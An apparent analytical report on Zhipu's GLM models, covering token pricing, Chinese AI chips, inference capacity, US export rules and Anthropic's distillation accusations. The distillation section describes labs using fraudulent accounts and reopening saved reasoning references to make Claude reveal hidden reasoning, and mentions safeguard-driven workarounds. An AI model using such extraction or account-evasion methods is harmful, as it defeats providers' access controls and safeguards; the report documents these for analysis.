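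Zhipu had already raised its prices on 12 February, by 30–60% for the Coding Plan and 67–100% for the API, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). In March, management said API prices were 83% higher than in December and demand had kept growing. It wanted to charge for the value of difficult work instead of adding a fixed margin to its costs. Demand also exceeded Zhipu's computing capacity, so the company could lose some customers to a price rise and still sell all the capacity it had.

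The Coding Plan's largest price rise came in the summer. The Pro tier went from 149 to 538 yuan a month, with a new token-based credit system, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*. LatePost reported a new price of 118 yuan, presumably for Lite, the cheapest tier.

#### Why an agent's average price is lower

LatePost put the average price of GLM-5.2's tokens at 8.8 yuan per million. The average depends on the mix of tokens, and several mixes give about this result. One is 20% new input, 60% cached input and 20% output:

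$$0.2 \times 1.40 + 0.6 \times 0.26 + 0.2 \times 4.40 \approx 1.32 \text{ dollars} \approx 8.8 \text{ yuan}$$

A coding agent has a very different mix, because it sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 100 steps. At each step, it writes 500 tokens and receives 1,000 tokens from its tools. If the server finds all the earlier text in its cache, the session costs:

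| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9.3 million | $0.26 | $2.42 |
| New input | 0.12 million | $1.40 | $0.17 |
| Output | 0.05 million | $4.40 | $0.22 |
| Total | 9.5 million | $0.30 on average | $2.81 |

The average price is about 2 yuan per million tokens, less than a quarter of LatePost's figure. Cached input makes up 86% of the bill, so for this kind of work the cache price matters more than the much higher output price. Without the cache, the session would cost about $13.40.

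A developer who runs ten such sessions every working day would spend about 4,150 yuan a month, the same as 26 of LatePost's average users combined. At API prices, the Pro tier's 538 yuan would pay for only 28 sessions, so a subscription that allows many more is good value for a heavy user. It may be a bad deal for Zhipu, which would help explain the price rise and the switch to credits.

The growing use of agents may also explain why Zhipu's revenue grew less than its token use and prices would suggest. Token use rose about 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, while the average API price roughly doubled, which together should have raised revenue about 80-fold. The ARR figures imply a rise of only about 24-fold, from roughly $67 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Customers therefore seem to have paid about 40% less per token on average, even though Zhipu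 raised its prices. Rereading cached text would have this effect, as would free trials, subscriptions and cheaper models such as GLM-5.3-Flash.

### Cheap tokens, but many of them

A low token price doesn't make a model cheap if it needs a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis measured how much each model wrote and what it cost, on average, per task in the June version of its Intelligence Index:

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
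|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 | $0.46 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 26,000 | $0.25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 35,000 | $0.31 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 37,000 | $0.05 |

GLM-5.2 cost $0.46 per task, 84% more than GLM-5.1, although their token prices were the same. Its 43,000 output tokens accounted for about $0.19 of that, and input for the remaining $0.27 or so. By the same calculation, GLM-5.1's output cost about $0.11 per task and its input $0.14. Most of the increase therefore came from input tokens, probably because GLM-5.2 took more steps and processed its history again at each one.

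GLM-5.2 was still the cheapest model at its level of performance, according to Artificial Analysis' comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a ninth as much and scored seven points lower, which makes it the better choice for work it can do reliably. On harder jobs, a failed attempt and the time someone spends fixing it can easily cost more than the 41 cents saved.

In its half-year results, Zhipu cites Artificial Analysis data from late August and describes the cost per task as stable at around $0.20 across six models from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3. That is hard to reconcile with the June figure of $0.46 for GLM-5.2, unless prices or the method of calculation changed.

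Users can reduce the cost by choosing a lower reasoning effort. Reasoning made up about 37,000 of the 43,000 output tokens per task and cost $0.16. Turning it off would directly save about a third of the bill, but the model would probably fail more often.

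## What are the 50,000 Chinese AI chips for, and how much can they do?

Zhipu uses the 50,000 chips for inference, to keep up with customers' requests. It hasn't named their makers. If they are the Huawei or Moore Threads models that outsiders suspect, they can do roughly the work of 25,000 to 30,000 Nvidia H100s, which date from 2022. The Chinese chips' limited memory is the biggest problem for long coding tasks. By the end of August, Zhipu had more than 100,000 Chinese chips in use, far too few to fill the one-gigawatt data centre that news outlets described in July.

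### Which chips are they?

Three weeks after TechNode reported the 50,000 chips, Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* described a cluster of over 100,000 chips. The larger figure may include the 50,000 and a similar number of older chips, or Zhipu may have added more in late August.

Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash, which it tested that month, was the first model for which it handled very heavy public traffic entirely on Chinese chips. GLM-5.2 can also run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis lists three programs that can run it on them. But Zhipu was probably still using imported chips for some of GLM-5.2's traffic when the 50,000 figure came out.

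LatePost reported that the chips may come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Zhipu would not confirm this. Exame's *O misterioso modelo de IA da China que roda em chips chineses* (2026) states as fact that these three companies supplied the chips, and names Moore Threads' MTT S5000 as the main one. In *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, the blogger Alderson assumes the chips are Huawei's because he thinks no other Chinese maker could plausibly supply so many.

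Zhipu says a fourth maker, Cambricon, is one of seven whose chips can run GLM-5, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*. That doesn't mean Zhipu uses them for its own service. Zhipu has not published how many chips of each kind it has, how many tokens they process per second or how much power they use.

### Zhipu probably rents most of them

Zhipu's accounts suggest that other companies own most of the chips. On 30 June, all its property and equipment was worth 855 million yuan, of which 360 million came from a company it had bought in May. Even the whole amount, divided among 50,000 chips, would come to only 17,000 yuan (about $2,500) per chip, a small fraction of what such chips cost.

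Zhipu could have bought chips in July or August, after raising 27 billion yuan from a share sale. But at the end of June it had no outstanding commitments to buy equipment, and on 31 August it had no specific plans for major purchases.

But Zhipu's spending on rented computing was growing fast. Prepayments, mainly for computing services, rose from 116 million yuan in December to 1.24 billion in June. Unpaid bills for such services nearly doubled, to 1.43 billion yuan. Zhipu lists its reliance on other companies' computing resources as a risk, because an interruption or a price rise would hurt its business.

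### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

Three chip specifications matter most for running a language model. Memory capacity determines how much of the model and its stored context fits on the chip. Memory bandwidth is how quickly the chip can fetch that data. Computing speed is how much arithmetic the chip can do per second.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Trillion operations per second | Power |
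|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 96 GB | About 3 TB/s | About 1,600 (8-bit) | About 600 W |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1,000 (8-bit) | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | About 2,000 (8-bit) | 700 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | About 2,000 (8-bit) | 700 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | About 35,000 (4-bit) | About 2,000 W |

The 910C and Rubin figures are from Alderson, who warns that reliable numbers are hard to find. Other accounts list 128 GB of memory for the 910C. The S5000 figures are from Exame, and the H100 and H200 figures are from Nvidia.

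According to its specifications, the 910C has about 80% of the H100's computing speed and 90% of its bandwidth. Alderson estimates its real speed at around 60% of the H100's, and adds that it can't directly use FP8, a compact number format common in AI models, which probably slows it further. At 60%, 50,000 of these chips would equal 30,000 H100s. The S5000 has about half the H100's computing speed and bandwidth, so 50,000 of those would equal about 25,000 H100s.

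However, the H100 is four years old. Alderson estimates that Nvidia's current Rubin chip does about ten times as much work as a 910C. By that estimate, about 5,000 Rubin chips could replace all 50,000.

### Why memory limits long coding tasks

Zhipu says in its half-year results that the main technical constraints of Chinese chips are memory capacity and bandwidth, and that these limits make a million-token context particularly hard to support.

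The parameters of the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 take up about 750 GB of memory, and AI chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight 910Cs have 768 GB by Alderson's figure, which leaves almost no memory for handling customers' requests. Eight S5000s have only 640 GB, so they can't hold the model, and neither can eight H100s. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves about 378 GB free.

An operator could spread the model over sixteen 910Cs, leaving about 49 GB free on each. The KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens, has to fit into this space. A GLM-5 session of 128,000 tokens needs about 6.25 GiB (6.7 GB) of cache, according to Umans' *GLM-5 vs Kimi-K2.5*. In the simplest arrangement, every chip keeps a full copy of each session's cache, so the 16 chips together can hold only seven sessions. If they divided the cache perfectly, they could hold about 117. Both figures are upper limits,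 because the chips also need working space.

Coding agents make this worse because they resend their whole history at every step, so the server needs to keep the cache between steps. In a 100-step session that ends with about 170,000 tokens of context, discarding the cache after every step would increase the input the server has to process nearly 80-fold, from about 120,000 tokens to 9.4 million.

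Memory bandwidth matters most while the model generates text, because the chip has to keep fetching parameters and cached results. Serving many requests together uses bandwidth more efficiently, since they can share some of those fetches. A chip with little memory can hold fewer requests at once, so it benefits less from this sharing. Computing speed matters more when the model first processes a long prompt.

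Alderson reports that Huawei's newer 950 series reflects this difference, with one version for reading prompts that has slower memory and another for writing responses that has faster memory. Both support FP8, but he sees no meaningful increase in computing speed over the 910C.

### How many tokens can 50,000 chips process?

The best clue is the anonymous test of GLM-5.3-Flash, which processed 62 trillion tokens in six days. If all 100,000 chips worked on it, each averaged

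$$\frac{62 \times 10^{12}}{6 \times 86{,}400 \times 100{,}000} \approx 1{,}200 \text{ tokens per second}$$

At that rate, 50,000 chips would process about 5.2 trillion tokens a day. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, compared with 18 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash, so its daily total might be closer to 2.3 trillion. That is enough for roughly 240,000 coding sessions of 9.5 million tokens each.

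This estimate is very rough. It may be too low because the test traffic may not have kept every chip busy, or too high because GLM-5.3-Flash uses a different kind of attention that needs less memory as well as less arithmetic. According to Exame, Zhipu says the model's cache is 4.4 times smaller than that of GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture as GLM-5.2. Most of the 62 trillion tokens were probably input, much of it cached, and the same chips could generate far fewer tokens than they could process as input.

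### Did Zhipu really build a one-gigawatt data centre?

On 21 July, TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reported that Zhipu had finished construction. According to Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026), the company's shares rose 37% amid such reports.

Bloomberg reported the story, citing people familiar with the matter. According to World Journal's retelling, *中國智譜採用國產晶片 建成巨型AI數據中心 自建算力邁大步*, the site was partly operating and Zhipu had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A gigawatt would supply about 750,000 homes.

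A 910C uses about 600 watts by itself. Assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip to include its share of the other processors, the network and the cooling:

| Number of chips | Power at 1.5 kW each |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (one cluster) | 15 megawatts |
| 50,000 | 75 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts |
| 667,000 | 1 gigawatt |

The 50,000 chips would use 75 megawatts, assuming each draws 1.5 kilowatts. Even if each drew twice that, the total would be only 150 megawatts.

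Filling the site would also take more chips than Zhipu could easily get. According to Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2*, Huawei planned to make enough parts for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips. A gigawatt's worth of 910Cs would exceed Huawei's planned 910C output for the year, while 50,000 would be about 8% of it.

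The gigawatt figure most likely refers to the power the site could eventually use. Zhipu could have finished the buildings while most of the space for chips was still empty. It may not own the site, because a data centre of this size costs billions of dollars and Zhipu's accounts show nothing on that scale. The reports don't make clear whether the 50,000 chips are there.

### Getting more work out of the same chips

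Better software can increase the number of tokens a chip processes, but Zhipu and others measured the main gains on different hardware:

| Change | Reported result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| LayerSplit | 10% to 132% more throughput | GPUs of an unnamed type |
| ZCube | Reportedly up to 15% more throughput | Not stated |
| TileRT | 400 tokens per second | Not stated |
| Multi-token prediction | At least 8 times as many simultaneous requests | 32 Nvidia H200s |
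| Zhipu's engine for Chinese chips | 3 times the performance | Chinese chips of an unnamed type |

#### Splitting the cache

LayerSplit removes the duplicate copies of the KV cache. Each chip stores the cache for only some of the model's layers and sends it to the other chips just before they need it. Most of this transfer happens while the indexer is selecting tokens, so it causes little delay.

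According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, Zhipu tested LayerSplit with GLM-5.1 on requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, with 90% of the input already in the cache. The gain grew with the length of the request. At the top of the range, throughput rose by 132%, so the same chips handled 2.3 times as much work. A service that mostly answers short questions would gain much less.

The idea should suit Chinese chips because they are short of memory, but it also depends on fast connections between chips. If sending the cache takes longer than selecting the tokens, the chips have to wait, which reduces the gain.

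#### A better network

ZCube is a design for the network that connects the chips. Large models send a lot of data between chips, because their experts are spread over many chips and the results of reading a prompt often have to move to other chips that write the response. A 15% increase in throughput would cut the time per token by 13% ($1 - 1/1.15$), presumably because the chips spend less time waiting for data.

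A network design isn't tied to one make of chip, so ZCube could help a Chinese cluster too. The gain could be larger or smaller there, depending on how much time the cluster's chips now spend waiting.

#### Faster answers for one customer

In May, Zhipu began offering GLM-5.1 at 400 tokens per second. *GLM-5.1 Reaching 400 Tokens/s* (2026) estimates that this is at least 80 times as fast as people read. The service uses TileRT, software that shortens the wait between computing steps. GLM-5.1 wrote an average of 26,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' index, which would take just over a minute at 400 tokens per second.

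This shortens each customer's wait, but it doesn't necessarily let Zhipu serve more customers, as two tests of GLM-5.2 on Nvidia hardware show. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reports more than 500 tokens per second, or about 63 per chip, on eight B300s handling a single request. llm-d, an open-source project for running models on clusters, got 5,647 tokens per second, or 176 per chip, from 32 H200s handling 128 requests, although each customer received only about 44 tokens per second. The B300 is newer and faster, but each one produced about a third as many tokens as an H200 because all eight were serving one customer at top speed.

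Reducing the waiting between steps would also help on a Chinese chip, but engineers would have to adapt the software to each design. Lower bandwidth would probably reduce the top speed. Alderson already finds Zhipu's own API noticeably slower than those of Western companies that run the same models.

#### Software for Chinese chips

Zhipu's own result is the most relevant because it comes from Chinese chips. Zhipu built a new engine for them on top of SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The engine uses separate groups of chips to process images, read prompts and write answers, so Zhipu can expand each group as needed. An agent running on GLM-5.3 also helped engineers write and improve the low-level code, which Zhipu says halved development time.

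The engine does extra arithmetic so that each chip fetches less data, and sends data between chips instead of storing more copies. The extra arithmetic particularly suits the S5000, which can do about 625 operations for every byte it fetches, compared with about 410 on the H200. The S5000 is therefore more likely to have spare computing speed while it waits for memory.

Zhipu says performance tripled from its first version on the same hardware. In the same document, it also describes a "300% improvement", which would strictly mean four times the performance. Zhipu did not publish the starting speed, so neither figure shows how fast the service is. A threefold improvement would also be easier if the first version was poor.

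### What could explain an 80% fall in cost per token?

Zhipu says the cost of processing a token fell by 80% between the start of 2026 and late August. It doesn't specify which models, chips or kinds of token it compared, and several changes could have contributed to the drop.

Tripling performance through software at the same running cost would cut the cost per token by 67%, and a further 40% reduction would bring the total to 80%. But the threefold gain is relative to Zhipu's first attempt on Chinese chips, not to the service it ran in January, so its share of the fall is unknown.

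Slower chips can still lower costs if they are cheap enough. A chip that runs at half the speed does the same work for the same money if it costs half as much per hour to rent and run. Zhipu has not published what it pays for its chips.

GLM-5.3-Flash uses less than half as many active parameters as GLM-5.2 and sells at a tenth of the price. If it also cost a tenth as much to run and handled 89% of all tokens, the average cost per token would fall by about 80%, even if every other model cost the same to run as before ($1 - 0.9 \times 0.89 \approx 0.2$).

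As customers use more agents, cached input makes up a larger share of tokens. It takes little computation, so the average cost per token falls even if no individual task gets cheaper.

The 80% fall is therefore believable as an average, but it is poor evidence that GLM-5.2 became five times cheaper to run, or that Chinese chips caused the fall.

Zhipu also says that the cost per token for coding on Chinese chips is now comparable to that on "mainstream imported GPUs". It doesn't name those GPUs, and the comparison would look very different with an H100 than with a Rubin. The wording is also harder to trust because, according to CnTechPost, Zhipu had already called its models' efficiency on Chinese chips comparable to that on leading foreign ones in March. If that was true, it is odd that performance could triple and still be only "comparable" in August.

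Alderson is much more pessimistic. He calculates from the specifications that Rubin does two to three times as much work per watt as the 910C, but guesses that it actually produces about five times as many tokens per watt, because the 910C has small memory and less mature software. Electricity usually makes up 10–20% of the cost of running a cluster. Using five times as much electricity could raise that share to about half.

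His fivefold figure is a guess, and Zhipu may pay low prices for both chips and electricity. An outside test would need to run the same model and the same coding sessions on Chinese and Nvidia chips. llm-d has published the Nvidia side of such a comparison for GLM-5.2. Renting H200s cost 5 to 8 cents per million input tokens and $1.92 to $3.55 per million output tokens, before other expenses. Zhipu has published no equivalent figures for Chinese chips.

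### Signs that Zhipu was short of chips

CnTechPost reported that demand for Zhipu's models had exceeded its computing capacity since February. The clearest sign was the limit on Coding Plan sales, which Zhipu lifted on 31 July. The 50,000 chips came into use at about the same time, so they probably helped Zhipu lift the limit, though the price rise would also have curbed demand.

Heavy use had also affected the quality of answers. Zhipu's systems were handling hundreds of millions of requests a day from coding agents, and some users of the GLM-5 models received garbled or repetitive text. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* reports that Zhipu couldn't reproduce the problem under normal conditions, but its engineers saw three to five failures in every 10,000 requests when they simulated heavy traffic. In one of the two faults they found, one part of the system reused memory before another part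 had finished writing to it. The engineers fixed both faults with stricter timing checks, and designed LayerSplit because reading long prompts had become a bottleneck.

Other Chinese companies were short of capacity too. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July after demand for Kimi K3 surged, World Journal reports.

Buying more Chinese chips can't solve this quickly. According to Xataka, SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, was running its most advanced reliable production lines at more than 93% of capacity, and a lack of Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory limited how many AI chips Huawei could assemble.

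Zhipu has been trying to make better use of the chips it can get. In June, it paid 292 million yuan for 60% of XCore Sigma, whose software helps models run on different makes of chip. The Information reported that Zhipu was also considering its own chip, designed specifically for GLM models, and had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese design companies. Such a chip could process more tokens with the same amount of silicon, but if Zhipu had it made in China, it would compete with other Chinese AI chips for scarce production lines and memory.

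## Does Zhipu's progress depend on American models and chips?

Zhipu's progress probably depends in part on American models and chips, though the evidence is stronger for its later models than for GLM-5.2. Zhipu doesn't seem to have said which chips it used to train GLM-5.2, and the popular claim that it used only Huawei chips has no good source. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of training on Claude's reasoning, but the activity it describes probably came too late to affect GLM-5.2 much. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, and an anonymous source partly blames American countermeasures.

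### Did Zhipu train GLM-5.2 only on Huawei chips?

Jinju Hong wrote in the South Korean outlet DigitalToday that Zhipu said it had trained GLM-5.2 only on Huawei's Ascend chips, without any Nvidia hardware. Hong was retelling an article about the model that the crypto news site Decrypt published on 18 June, two days after the weights went online. Hong quoted no statement or document from Zhipu.

In February, before GLM-5.2 came out, a Hugging Face post titled *GLM-5* credited Reuters with reporting that Zhipu had trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips, using Huawei's MindSpore software. The post added that Zhipu hadn't confirmed this. But Reuters, citing a company statement, had written on 11 February that Zhipu developed GLM-5 "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The word "developed" could suggest that Zhipu also trained the model on those chips, but the sentence refers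 only to inference.

Zhipu announced in January that it had trained GLM-Image, a smaller model, on Huawei's Ascend chips, as Digital Applied, a digital agency, points out. The announcement was true, but it may have added to the confusion. Zhipu made no such announcement about GLM-5. Training its flagship on Huawei hardware would have been excellent publicity, so Zhipu's silence is some evidence that it didn't. The evidence is weak because a company under US restrictions may prefer not to discuss its suppliers at all.

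Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5*, doesn't seem to name the chips used for training, but Zhipu probably used Nvidia chips for at least some of its reinforcement learning experiments. Its training software selected tokens with a function from PyTorch rather than MindSpore. Zhipu had also tried a version written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, but training broke down within a few steps. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA code.

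Zhipu clearly had other hardware in mind for inference. DeepSeek had fitted the attention step in its V3 model to Nvidia's H800, and Zhipu considered that design unsuitable for other chips. Zhipu's own design used a third fewer attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step), which reduced the arithmetic needed to generate text.

None of this rules out training on Chinese chips. But GLM-5.2 probably builds on GLM-5's base model, so a claim that Zhipu used no Nvidia hardware would have to be true of both models' training.

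### What do the US restrictions block?

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Listed companies can lose access to American chips, software and cloud services (DW, 2026).

According to the Hugging Face post, Zhipu lacks access to Nvidia's H100 and H200 because of the listing. However, any H100 shipment to China had needed a licence since 2022, whoever the buyer was. The listing probably mattered more for weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20. Zhipu still had reason to support these chips, because its customers might own some. In July 2025 it advertised that GLM-4.5 could run on eight H20s, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*.

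Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing them. US officials say Moonshot probably trained models on Nvidia servers in Thailand. No one seems to have publicly accused Zhipu of anything similar.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, describes its main provisions:

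- Data centres outside the US need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold equal to about 750 H100s.
- Operators that already provided such services have 90 days to get one, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with exceptions for some American companies.

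A rough calculation shows what 750 H100s can do. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens required

$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (28.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second. If training used 40% of that speed, 750 chips would need about 264 days. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning and the extra computation for attention over long texts. A company below the threshold could still do useful experiments, but it would struggle to train a new flagship from scratch.

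### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many tasks, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them. For a task $x$ and an answer $y$ that the teacher wrote, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This loss is lower when the student gives a higher probability to each token the teacher generated. The calculation is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that the text comes from another model. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters or probabilities, so the method works on a closed model that returns only text.

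AI companies regularly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The technique is not illegal in itself, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The dispute is over companies that get around access restrictions to copy a competitor's model on a large scale.

The most valuable material is a model's reasoning before it answers, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's API returns a coded reference to Claude's reasoning, which lets Claude continue from it later without showing the customer the full text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to write out the reasoning they referred to.

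Even a few billion tokens of such material could matter, although they would be only about one ten-thousandth of GLM-5's training text. In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from a task it never solves. Training on copied solutions can get it to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

### Why a model's behaviour proves little

A model could call itself Claude, or use phrases typical of Claude, even if its developer had never sent Claude a request. It may have learned to do so from Claude conversations on the public web, or from transcripts that its developer bought from someone else. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought some of its training data this way.

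A model that sounds nothing like Claude could still have learned from it, because a developer can remove names and typical phrases from the data before training. Similar scores or errors are weak evidence that one model learned from another, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

Companies that serve closed models have better evidence because they can see the requests. Anthropic based its February accusations against other Chinese companies on IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Such records can show who collected the answers, but they are less useful for showing which model a company later trained on them or how much that model improved.

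### What does Anthropic accuse Zhipu of?

Anthropic reported on 10 September that Zhipu had used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in June to collect Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, then sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning step. If they were spread evenly over the accounts, each account made about 280 requests a day, which a busy coding agent could easily do. This helps explain why such a campaign is hard to spot one account at a time.

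Anthropic also says Zhipu used Claude to write training tasks and solutions, filter data and grade other models' answers. In its report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, but not Zhipu, of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude.

The total for all the companies is sometimes given as more than 200 million exchanges, but the minimum figures in Anthropic's report add up to about 190 million:

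| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Zhipu accounts for just under 2% of the total, but Anthropic counted only 17 days for Zhipu, compared with three months for Alibaba and Moonshot. Per day, Zhipu sent nearly as many requests as Moonshot.

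#### Could this have helped GLM-5.2?

If the 17 days that Anthropic counted were consecutive and included at least one day in July, they began on 15 June at the earliest. Zhipu had announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June and was already offering it to subscribers by 15 June.

Anthropic doesn't say the days were consecutive, so some of the activity could have come earlier. But Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, only 16 days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, so its answers could have contributed at most to a late stage of training.

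Zhipu could still have used earlier Claude models without Anthropic noticing or reporting it. But when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February, it didn't accuse Zhipu, which is some evidence that Zhipu wasn't running a large campaign then.

The timing fits GLM-5.3, released in August, much better. Anthropic describes a separate campaign before that release, in which Zhipu built hacking puzzles from public data on software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards made the results worse.

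#### Does the US government's advisory name Zhipu?

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse Zhipu of collecting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September. It names Zhipu (as Z.AI), DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

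That amount is plausible given Anthropic's figures. At 3,000 tokens each, the 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning step would come to about 2.3 billion tokens.

However, the advisory and Anthropic's report are not fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both compete with Zhipu, pushed strongly for the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). But the charge about GPT-5.5 goes beyond what Anthropic could see on its own servers, so the agencies must have had at least one other source for it.

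Zhipu doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations as having no basis in fact or law. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that in July, after similar accusations against Moonshot, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models but also argued that distillation was common in both countries. Neither response addresses the accounts and dates in Anthropic's report. Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its claims.

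### What best explains Zhipu's progress?

Of the explanations for Zhipu's progress, its own methods are the easiest for outsiders to check. Other researchers have tested versions of its shared token selection and its reinforcement learning, with mixed but often good results. These methods help explain how GLM-5.2 handles long texts with less computation and how it learned to do long tasks, but not how much of its skill came from its training data, which Zhipu has mostly kept private.

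Zhipu's published training methods also make some use of American models. For GLM-5's mathematics and science training, Zhipu chose problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but "stronger teacher models" such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could. The American models confirmed that the hard problems were solvable, and GLM-5 then learned from its own attempts. Zhipu therefore depended on them less than if it had trained GLM-5 to copy their answers. Without them, it could have used human experts or another strong model, probably at a higher cost.

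Distillation more convincingly explains part of GLM-5.3's progress, because all of its gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training, when copied reasoning would help most. Zhipu attributes the model's much better hacking skills to practice at finding flaws. Anthropic's account could also be true, because the model could have learned from another model's solutions before practising.

Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. The Reuters review concludes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Some experts doubt that distillation alone explains how fast Chinese models are improving, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*.

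Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House official argued in April that distilled models can appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. GLM-5.2's results partly fit that description, since it did well on many familiar tests and poorly on CAISI's private one. But training for familiar kinds of tasks would produce the same pattern without any copying.

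The evidence on foreign chips is the weakest. The CUDA experiments suggest that Zhipu had some Nvidia hardware, but they don't show how much it had, where it was or whether GLM-5.2 needed it. Zhipu could have bought the hardware before the listing or rented it.

### Why is GLM-5.5 late?

GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.2. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release it in November. Only one of them gave reasons for the delay, saying that better defences against distillation were partly responsible. The same person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new export rule could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu didn't immediately comment.

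The export rule can't explain much of the delay so far. It took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly ready. Existing operators also have until February to get licences, so Zhipu wouldn't necessarily lose its rented chips at once.

If the source is right about the rule, though, Zhipu probably depends on American chips abroad. A rule about foreign data centres would do little direct harm to a company that trained only on Chinese chips in China, but it could increase competition for those chips. Moonshot, for example, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

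Defences against distillation could have caused delays before November. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to verify their identity, and it prevents new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A source told Reuters that such defences had slowed Moonshot too, and that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If Zhipu can do the same, losing access to Claude would delay it but not stop it.

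The defences should also matter less for pre-training. For GLM-5, Zhipu tried to exclude AI-generated text from the mathematical and scientific documents it used at that stage. If it did so again, not having Claude's answers would mainly slow the later training on reasoning and agent tasks.

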